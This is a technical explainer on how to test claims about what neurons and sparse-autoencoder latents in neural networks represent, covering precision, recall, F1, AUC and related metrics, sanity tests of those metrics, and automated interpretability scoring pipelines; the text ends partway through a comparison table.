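# Evaluating Claims About Features Inside Neural Networks: Precision, Recall and Completeness

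## What it means to say what a feature represents

Interpretability research studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A typical finding pairs one number inside the network with a short description of when it rises. For example, one number rises when a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another when the passage is in Arabic script. Researchers use such descriptions to trace why a model gave an answer, to watch for dangerous content, and to change a model's behavior by editing the number directly. All of these uses assume that the description is right, but a description that looks right on the twenty examples someone inspected can still be much too broad or too narrow for everything else. Checking it requires methods mostly drawn from ordinary statistics, and some care about what the description is supposed to be true of.

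### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's activations. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations at every token, so a neuron has a separate value for each token.

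The natural first step in interpreting a neuron is to collect the inputs on which its value is highest and look for what they have in common, but often they have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

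Superposition has been the usual explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret. A layer with 512 neurons has only 512 numbers, while the text may have many more properties worth tracking. If each property is rare, the network can give each one its own direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of neurons. Some of these directions overlap, but the network can tolerate this because two overlapping properties seldom occur together. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it responds to a mix of unrelated properties.

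Training can produce a neuron that responds to unrelated contexts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive kinds of input context, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to both A and B.

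A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first in the hope of undoing the mixing. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, works as follows. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of activations at one token. An encoder computes one value for each of $F$ learned units, called latents:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

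Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimize the loss, which is the average over many tokens of

$$\sum_{j} (x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

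Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th number in $\mathbf{x}$, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The sum of squares measures the reconstruction error. The other sum penalizes every latent in use, so that most latents end up at exactly zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the factor $\ell_i$, training could shrink the penalty almost to zero by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ long, with no gain in sparsity.

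The full list of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than $\mathbf{x}$. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

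This loss rewards reconstruction from few latents and does not measure meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of any particular underlying structure as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found none that was satisfactory.

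Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that "feature" has come to refer to several ideas, which is why many authors now say "latent" for what an autoencoder learns. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the neutral word "unit" for the thing under test. A unit is anything that yields one number per input, whether a neuron, a direction in activation space or an SAE latent. A feature is then a unit that someone proposes as meaningful. It counts as a true feature only if the model uses it or an experimenter planted it in a synthetic test.

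Which units deserve the effort is again an open question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that transform each token's activations separately) are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that architectural problems and weak tools, not superposition, made Inception v1's late layers look incoherent. He reports that with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make a similar case for language models. However, a forum reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found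 that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

Researchers who favor neurons as the unit of analysis and those who favor latents can both accept that one neuron is active on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) accept this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, but report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Descriptions of neurons and latents should be tested in the same way, whichever unit turns out to be best.

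### Four claims in one sentence

A researcher who says that a latent "represents Arabic script" may be making at least four claims, and good evidence for one may have very little bearing on the others.

To say what a feature represents may mean to give a description that predicts when the feature is active. A person who has the description and a new input, but cannot look inside the network, should be able to guess whether the feature is active on that input.

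Saying that a feature represents a concept may mean that the feature detects it. Someone who sees only the feature's value should then be able to tell whether the concept, such as Arabic script, is present. Testing this claim involves the same inputs and activity as testing whether a description predicts the feature's activity, but the standard of truth is different. Predictions are checked against the feature's activity, which anyone with access to the network can read off exactly. To check detection, a judge has to decide whether the concept is present, and the judge can be wrong. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for DNA sequences using a simple formula as the judge, and the formula missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases that the feature detected.

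The sentence may also mean that the feature has a stated effect on the output, for example that it makes Arabic characters more likely as the next token. A feature's effect can be almost completely unrelated to when it is active. In July 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, described a latent in the small language model Pythia that is active on a mix of function words and punctuation with no visible theme, but the tokens it promotes are "her", "she", "herself" and the like. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when that neuron is active does not mention John at all.

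The same group of units may be better at detecting a concept than at steering the model's behavior, or the reverse. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but steered the model's behavior about as well as trained methods.

Finally, someone may take the sentence as a claim of completeness, meaning that no other latent represents Arabic script. But a latent can represent Arabic script without being the only one that does. In a random sample of text, the latent that Bricken and colleagues studied was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script was active at exactly those places. Further latents also respond to Arabic script. There are several kinds of completeness,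 but all are properties of a set of features, so testing a single latent cannot establish them.

Published papers differ in which claims they make about a feature. Bricken and colleagues set out to show five things about each feature they examined closely: that the context is usually present when the feature is active, that the feature is usually active when the context is present, that the feature causes appropriate downstream behavior, that it does not correspond to any single neuron, and that a similar feature appears in a different model. For the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues list only two, that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behavior. They omit the requirement that the feature usually be active when the concept is present, and a reader who remembers the earlier paper could easily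 assume it still held.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence separately for each type of claim. For a description of a feature, selected activating examples alone count as weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples count as moderate. For a claim about the feature's role in the model's computation, even a targeted intervention that produces the predicted change in behavior counts as only moderate evidence.

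### What a testable claim has to fix

Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability research has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They argue that a hypothesis should be tested by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behavior. A description of a feature makes such predictions only once we specify several other things.

A claim about what a feature represents starts by naming the unit and its layer, because "the Arabic feature" could refer to any of several latents. Bricken and colleagues label theirs A/1/3450, which identifies the model, the autoencoder training run and the latent.

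The result also depends on the threshold above which the unit counts as active. For an SAE latent, this is usually zero. In many models neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so Oikarinen and colleagues instead count the top fraction of values, say the top 5%, as active. Of all the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active, 81% are in Arabic script, but the figure is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its value exceeds 5. A stricter threshold therefore makes the description look better on this measure. It also shrinks the set of Arabic tokens on which the latent counts as active, which can only weaken the claim that Arabic script turns the latent on. A top-5% rule would be far too loose for this latent, because Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so at most 2.6% of the tokens counted as active could be Arabic.

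The distribution of inputs matters at least as much. The 81% holds for text in which Arabic is very rare. If a researcher tested the same latent on a sample that was half Arabic, and its rates of activity on Arabic and on other tokens stayed the same, then by Bayes' rule the 81% would rise to more than 99.9%, with no change in the latent or the description. Changing the data can also change the description itself. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a description should be tested on inputs that were not used to write it.

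Before testing a description, researchers have to settle its wording, who or what judges whether an input fits it, and whether an "input" is a token or a whole passage. A passage can fit "mentions Arabic script" even when most of its tokens do not. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues used a formula as the judge. They scored each string $s$ by $\log\left(P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})/P(s)\right)$, which compares how likely the string is in Arabic text with how likely it is in the data overall. They say that they picked features for which such a formula exists, and that one for "text concerning fantasy games" would be difficult to define.

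The last thing to specify is which of the four claims is being made. A clumsy but testable version of the original sentence might read: "In text drawn from the model's training distribution, latent A/1/3450, in a dictionary trained on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, has a value above zero on tokens in Arabic script and on few others. The likelihood formula determines which tokens count as Arabic script, and the claim is only about when the latent is active."

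### Precision and recall of a description

To test the claim that a description predicts a feature's activity, we check whether each input fits the description and whether the feature is active on it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Feature active | Feature not active |
|---|---|---|
| Input fits the description | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Input does not fit | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

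The description is the predictor here. A false positive is an input on which the description wrongly predicts activity, and a false negative is an active input that the description fails to cover. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs that fit the description. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the description on which the feature is active. Neither ratio counts true negatives, which is an advantage for a rare feature because nearly every input is a true negative.

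Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two with a test set of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet neuron" is active only on the first three. Four candidate descriptions score as follows.

| Description | TP | FP | FN | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
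| animal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Dog" has perfect precision because the neuron is active on both images it fits. Its recall is two thirds because it leaves out the cat, the third active image. "Animal" fits all six images, so its recall is 1, but the neuron is active on only half of them, so its precision is one half. The correct answer, "pet", scores 1 on both measures. It ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, so we need a score that combines the two measures to distinguish it from all three.

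EleutherAI give the same pair of errors for a language feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many inactive cases as well as every active one. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the "won't" cases, although the feature is active wherever the description applies.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that many familiar complaints about descriptions reduce to low recall or low precision. If a polysemantic neuron activates on cats or cars, a description that mentions only cats is too narrow and loses recall. The description "birds" is too broad for a neuron that activates only on flying birds, so it loses precision. A description also loses precision if it names an object that appears in every strongly activating image but does not activate the neuron on its own.

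This also shows a limitation of a very common test, in which human raters look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and say whether the description fits them. The raters see only active inputs, so they can measure only recall, and a description as broad as "animal" would get a perfect score.

### Why the same numbers go by opposite names

The feature can also be treated as a detector of the concept, which swaps the false positives and false negatives in the table. An input that fits the concept but leaves the feature inactive was a false positive for the description and is a false negative for the detector. An input that activates the feature without fitting the concept changes from a false negative to a false positive. Precision and recall therefore swap too. As a dog detector, the pet neuron has a recall of 1 because it is active on both dogs, and a precision of 0.67 because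 one of the three inputs that activate it is a cat. As a description of the neuron, "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice between the two views arbitrary and note that published papers use both, so "precision" in one paper can be "recall" in another. The interpretability literature also has two terms of its own, which Bricken and colleagues define from the detector's side.

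| Question | Description predicts activity | Feature detects concept | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the feature is active, how often does the input fit? | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
| When the input fits, how often is the feature active? | Precision | Recall | Sensitivity |

From here on, unqualified "precision" and "recall" refer to the description, as in the column headed "Description predicts activity". The 81% for the Arabic latent is thus the recall of the description "Arabic script", although Bricken and colleagues report it as evidence of specificity. If a team used a latent as an alarm for dangerous text, and the description "dangerous text" had a recall of 0.98, then 98% of the alarms would be justified. The recall would not show how much dangerous text passed without an alarm, which depends on the description's precision. "Feature sensitivity" is a separate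 measure of how often a feature is active on new inputs that resemble its known activating examples, and it doesn't use a written description.

"Specificity" may also mislead readers who know the word from medicine. There it means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, which here would be the share of non-Arabic tokens on which the latent stays inactive. This share is high for any latent that is rarely active. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of tokens and 81% of the latent's active tokens, so the latent can be wrongly active on at most about 0.03% of all tokens. Its specificity in the medical sense is therefore at least 99.97%, even though nearly one in five of the tokens on which it is active are not Arabic.

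## Combining precision and recall in one score

Researchers combine precision and recall, or use another score that is supposed to fall when a description is either too broad or too narrow, because recall alone doesn't detect the first error and precision alone doesn't detect the second. Some popular scores barely change in response to one of these errors when the concept is rare, and most concepts that people look for in text are rare.

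### Two vectors and a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies follow one pattern. Each uses a metric to turn two vectors, computed over $n$ test inputs, into a single score. The activation vector contains the unit's value $a_i$ on each input, and the concept vector contains the probability $c_i$ that each input fits the description. With human raters, $c_i$ is the share who think it fits. Studies differ in their metric, their inputs, the source of the concept vector (people, labeled data, another model or generated inputs), and whether each entry stands for a whole input or a smaller piece such as a token.

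Some metrics need yes-or-no entries. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the unit counts as active on input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $C_i$ be 1 if $c_i$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

The first formula shows why human ratings of the most strongly activating inputs measure only recall. Of these $\sum_i A_i$ inputs, $\sum_i A_i C_i$ fit the description. On every other input $A_i$ is 0, so the raters' answers there would not change either sum.

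This also makes the evaluation cheap, because nobody has to label the other inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that labeling a full set of test images for one neuron and one description would cost about $600 with three raters per image.

### The main metrics

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

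$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so it rewards descriptions that do reasonably well on both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used F1 to check 300 automated descriptions of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. All 300 had scored at least 0.8 on an earlier test based on correlation, but they averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1.

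Intersection over union (IoU) rewards overlap between the set of active inputs and the set of fitting inputs:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, the two always put descriptions in the same order.

Pearson correlation uses the unit's actual values instead of a yes-or-no threshold. It rewards a description whose concept values rise and fall in step with the activations:

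$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages of the two vectors. Cosine similarity rewards the same kind of agreement without subtracting the averages, so a unit's average activation affects the score:

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) rewards giving active inputs higher concept values than inactive ones. If $i$ is a randomly chosen active input and $j$ a randomly chosen inactive one, then

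$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j)$$

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rewards a ranking in which the inputs with the highest concept values are nearly all active. To compute it, lower the cutoff for "fits the description" step by step through the values in the concept vector, and record the recall $R_k$ and precision $P_k$ at each step, starting from $R_0=0$:

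$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Mean activation difference (MAD) rewards a large gap between the unit's average value on inputs that fit and its average value on the rest:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\sum_i C_i a_i}{\sum_i C_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-C_i)\,a_i}{\sum_i (1-C_i)}$$

### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests that any metric should pass. Both start from a description that is correct for the unit, then damage its concept vector, which should lower the score. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds false positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels roughly doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001, and recorded the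 share of units with such a fall.

They applied the tests in eight settings:

- ImageNet photographs, with output neurons of a vision transformer and hidden neurons of a ResNet-50.
- Places365 scene photographs, with output and hidden neurons of a ResNet-18.
- The CUB200 bird dataset, with 112 attributes such as wing color. One set of units came from a model trained to predict the attributes, and the other from linear classifiers on the image model CLIP.
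- Web text of 204,800 tokens, with the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL that predict the 500 most common tokens.

They also simulated ideal units that match a concept perfectly. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 100,000 inputs, and the unit's value is 1 on exactly those inputs and 0 elsewhere. The correct description then scores 1 on every metric below. The first two columns of numbers give the score after deleting 50 of the 100 labels or adding 100 false ones. The last two give the average share of real units on which Oikarinen and colleagues saw the score fall.

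| Metric | Ideal unit, labels deleted | Ideal unit, labels added | Real units, labels deleted | Real units, labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
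| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |

A metric passed if it exceeded 90% on both tests, for both real and simulated units. Five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Eleven failed and two were borderline. Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which the description and the unit agree, failed both tests because, for a rare concept, nearly all of the agreement comes from inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive.

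Random false labels may be a poor imitation of a description that is too broad, so the researchers repeated the tests on ImageNet with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They replaced the correct concept with the next broader category or with its own largest subcategory. The same five metrics again scored above 90% on both tests.

### Why a rare concept defeats AUC and MAD

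AUC compares active inputs with inactive ones. In the worked case, only 100 of the 99,900 inactive inputs receive a false label. Each of these ties with the active inputs instead of ranking below them, and a tie scores half a point instead of a full point, so AUC falls by 50/99,900, or about 0.0005. The score is still 0.9995, even though half of the inputs that fit the description leave the unit inactive.

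MAD has the same weakness when labels are deleted. Deleting 50 labels moves 50 active inputs into the group labeled as lacking the concept. That group has 99,950 members, so its average activation rises only from 0 to 0.0005. If the concept were present in 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs, the same tests would produce easily noticeable drops, to 0.944 for AUC and 0.947 for MAD.

On the vision transformer's output neurons, AUC fell by more than 0.001 in 29% of cases when Oikarinen and colleagues added labels, but by more than 0.0001 in 85%. This partly supports using AUC, because such small differences might be enough to rank descriptions correctly if every input had a perfect label. With an imperfect judge or a modest sample, noise would often hide them.

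Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how large that sample must be in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They considered AUC with the roles reversed, so that the unit's value ranks the inputs and the presence of the concept is the ground truth. If a share $\rho$ of $n$ inputs contains the concept, their bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)\,n}$ for AUC and to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for accuracy. At $\rho=0.001$, AUC therefore needs about 1,000 times as many inputs as accuracy to reach the same bound. In their simulations of such a rare concept, the description's precision (which they call recall) was also much harder to estimate than its recall, because 10,000 random inputs contain only about ten that fit the description.

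The reversed AUC, unlike the ordinary one, does not penalize missing labels. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for descriptions of vision neurons, uses it together with MAD. The benchmark generates images from a description and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary control images. Some control images may also fit the description without being labeled as such, so it helps to use a metric that does not penalize missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this but warn against relying on such a metric alone, because it would also fail to penalize a description that is too narrow. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing vision neurons, still uses both the reversed AUC and MAD.

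The tests don't show that AUPRC is better than AUC for every rare concept. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that correcting two neighboring inputs ranked in the wrong order improves AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more near the top. They argue that the choice between the two scores should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, and not on rarity alone.

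### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement. A metric that fails should not be used alone, but one that passes may still have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, passes, but in a separate test of matching neurons to their known concepts, its score fell below 0.05 when they added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons. The other metrics' scores did not change. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so it does not affect what the neuron represents. The problem should be small for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs.

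The pass mark also applies to averages. On the output neurons of the Places365 model, F1 and IoU fell in only 57% of cases when labels were missing. A very strict activity threshold could explain this. Suppose a concept covers 100 inputs and the unit counts as active on only ten of them. F1 is then 20/110, or 0.18. If half of the labels are missing, including five of the ten on active inputs, F1 falls to 10/60, or 0.17. If six of those ten labels happen to remain, F1 rises to 12/60, or 0.20.

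The hidden neurons had no known correct description, so the researchers assigned each one the concept with the highest IoU. This choice may favor IoU and F1 in those settings.

The matching test, which provides some independent evidence, measured whether neurons scored higher when paired with the correct concept than with an incorrect one. It used mostly output neurons, whose correct concept is known. Pearson correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). AUC scored 0.77, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing a sanity test, so the two kinds of test do not fully agree. The researchers caution that output neurons may differ from hidden ones. On this evidence, Pearson correlation over a representative set of inputs is the best default, though it fails the extra labels test if the strongest activations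 make up half of the sample.

### Thresholds, weak activations and unequal costs

F1 and IoU depend on the activity threshold. For example, suppose a concept is present in 100 inputs. With a threshold of zero, the unit is active on 200 inputs, 90 of which contain the concept. With a stricter threshold, it is active on 50, 45 of which do.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 | F0.5 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
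| Zero | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The threshold has exchanged the values of precision and recall, and F1 hasn't moved. A report that gives only F1 would hide this.

Using the same threshold for every dictionary can also distort comparisons between them. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, at a threshold of 15, its own method yields more than 4,000 interpretable features, compared with more than 1,000 for two standard autoencoders and about 200 for a crosscoder. The paper acknowledges that this threshold may be unfair to the crosscoder, which is trained on several layers at once and combines their activations.

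*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. Pearson correlation needs no threshold either, but it gives little weight to weak activations. Suppose that only ten of 100,000 inputs fit a unit's description, and that the unit has the value 10 on those ten, 1 on 90 others and 0 on the rest. The correlation is 0.96, but with a threshold of zero, recall is 0.10 and F1 is 0.18. Correlation is the better guide if the weak activations are noise that the model ignores, and F1 is better if the model uses them.

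Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, note that many sparse autoencoder features are interpretable only when strongly active. They trained autoencoders whose latents can only be on or off, which made the features easier to interpret. But once they adjusted the scores for how often features are active, ordinary sparse autoencoders scored slightly higher.

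A description can also score lower if it covers only the strongest activations. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, estimating the correlation across all inputs. Average correlations were low, between 0.12 and 0.19. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The researchers think two newer methods, based on language models, did worse partly because they concentrated on the strongest activations and wrote descriptions that were too specific.

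A description can have a perfect F1 without explaining how large an activation is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit that has one activation level outside a list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. If the unit counts as active whenever it is above its lowest level, the description "inside a list" would have an F1 of 1, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two higher levels.

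F1 also treats precision and recall as equally important, which may not suit the user. The more general F-beta score lets the user weight them:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

*Reformulating van Rijsbergen's $F_{\beta}$ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) traces the $F_{\beta}$ score to van Rijsbergen's 1979 work on information retrieval and explains $\beta$ as how many times more important recall is than precision. Common values of $\beta$ are 0.5, 1 and 2.

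Someone tracing how a model reached an answer starts from the active features and reads their descriptions. They mainly need high recall, so that an active feature reliably indicates the concept, and might choose $\beta=2$. In the table, this favors the strict threshold over the threshold of zero, 0.75 to 0.50. When a feature is used as an alarm for dangerous text, low precision of the description means missed cases. Someone who would rather check false alarms than miss a real case might therefore choose $\beta=0.5$, which favors the threshold of zero by the same margin.

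Evaluators can also report the measures separately. Puri and colleagues give each feature four scores, three about when it is active and one about its effect on the output. One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Natural texts that activate the feature strongly tend to mention a belt, so two of the scores are high. But new sentences generated from the description often fail to activate the feature, so a third score, which measures this directly, is low. A user who sees the separate scores can tell that the description needs to be narrower.

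## How feature descriptions are scored in practice

All of these metrics need someone to decide which inputs fit the description. A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to describe or check, so researchers usually have one language model (the explainer) write the descriptions and another act as the judge. They call this automated interpretability. A low score may therefore mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explainer missed its meaning, or that the judge misapplied a good description.

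### One latent from text to score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pipeline behind Delphi, an open-source library that has become the standard tool for describing SAE latents. One of the paper's examples is a latent that is active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back".

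The pipeline begins by running the model on a large sample of text, here 10 million tokens, and recording where each latent is active. Some latents are active too rarely for a sample of this size. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active no more than 200 times, and half of those were never active. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, the shares fell to 15% and 1%.

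The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. For the example latent, it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate a return or reversal.

Finally, the judge receives this description and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. It picks a passage about the term "regression", one about game species that "were driven", and "We needed to go back". It rejects "baritone Christopher Dylan" and "except for students entering". The pipeline compares these predictions with the latent's recorded activity.

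A description based on the 40 passages with the strongest activations tends to be concise and good at excluding inactive passages, but it misses many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on passages from the whole range of activations cover more, though some are too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues found that the broader sample led to better scores on average. Earlier evaluations mostly tested only on the strongest activations, so they would not have shown this improvement.

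### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced simulation, the first widely used scoring procedure. The judge receives a description and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The company reported in its announcement that over 1,000 descriptions, roughly 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did.

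Simulation is expensive, so researchers usually run it on very little text. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which follows OpenAI's procedure, uses fragments of 64 tokens. GPT-4 writes a description from five of the 20 fragments with the highest average activation. GPT-3.5 then simulates the feature on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones.

Such a sample makes it easy to miss that a description is too broad. Take the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and suppose that one in ten occurrences of "stop" follows one of these words. In the five strong fragments, "stop" will nearly always follow "don't" or "won't", and the five random fragments will probably not contain "stop". The description "the word stop" then gets a correlation close to 1. On representative text, its precision would be 0.1 and its correlation about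 $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32. The sample also contains too few weak activations to show when a description fails to cover them. Both problems help explain why the descriptions that Huang and colleagues checked had high simulation scores but a much lower average F1.

Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues regarded correlation as a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring, a more resource-intensive test. In ablation scoring, researchers replace the real activations inside the model with simulated ones and measure how much of the model's behavior remains. Bills and colleagues also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, because a description could in principle let a language model predict activity without making sense to people.

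### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should mainly distinguish passages that activate an SAE latent from those that don't. A latent is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so most of the variation in its value comes from whether it is active at all. In detection and fuzzing, which have largely replaced simulation, the judge gives yes-or-no answers. Generation runs the test in reverse, starting from the description and producing the text.

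| Procedure | What the language model receives | What it returns | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Description and passage | Predicted activation at each token | Tolerates broad descriptions when most of the text activates the feature strongly |
| Detection | Description and several passages | Which passages activate the feature | Does not check which token is active |
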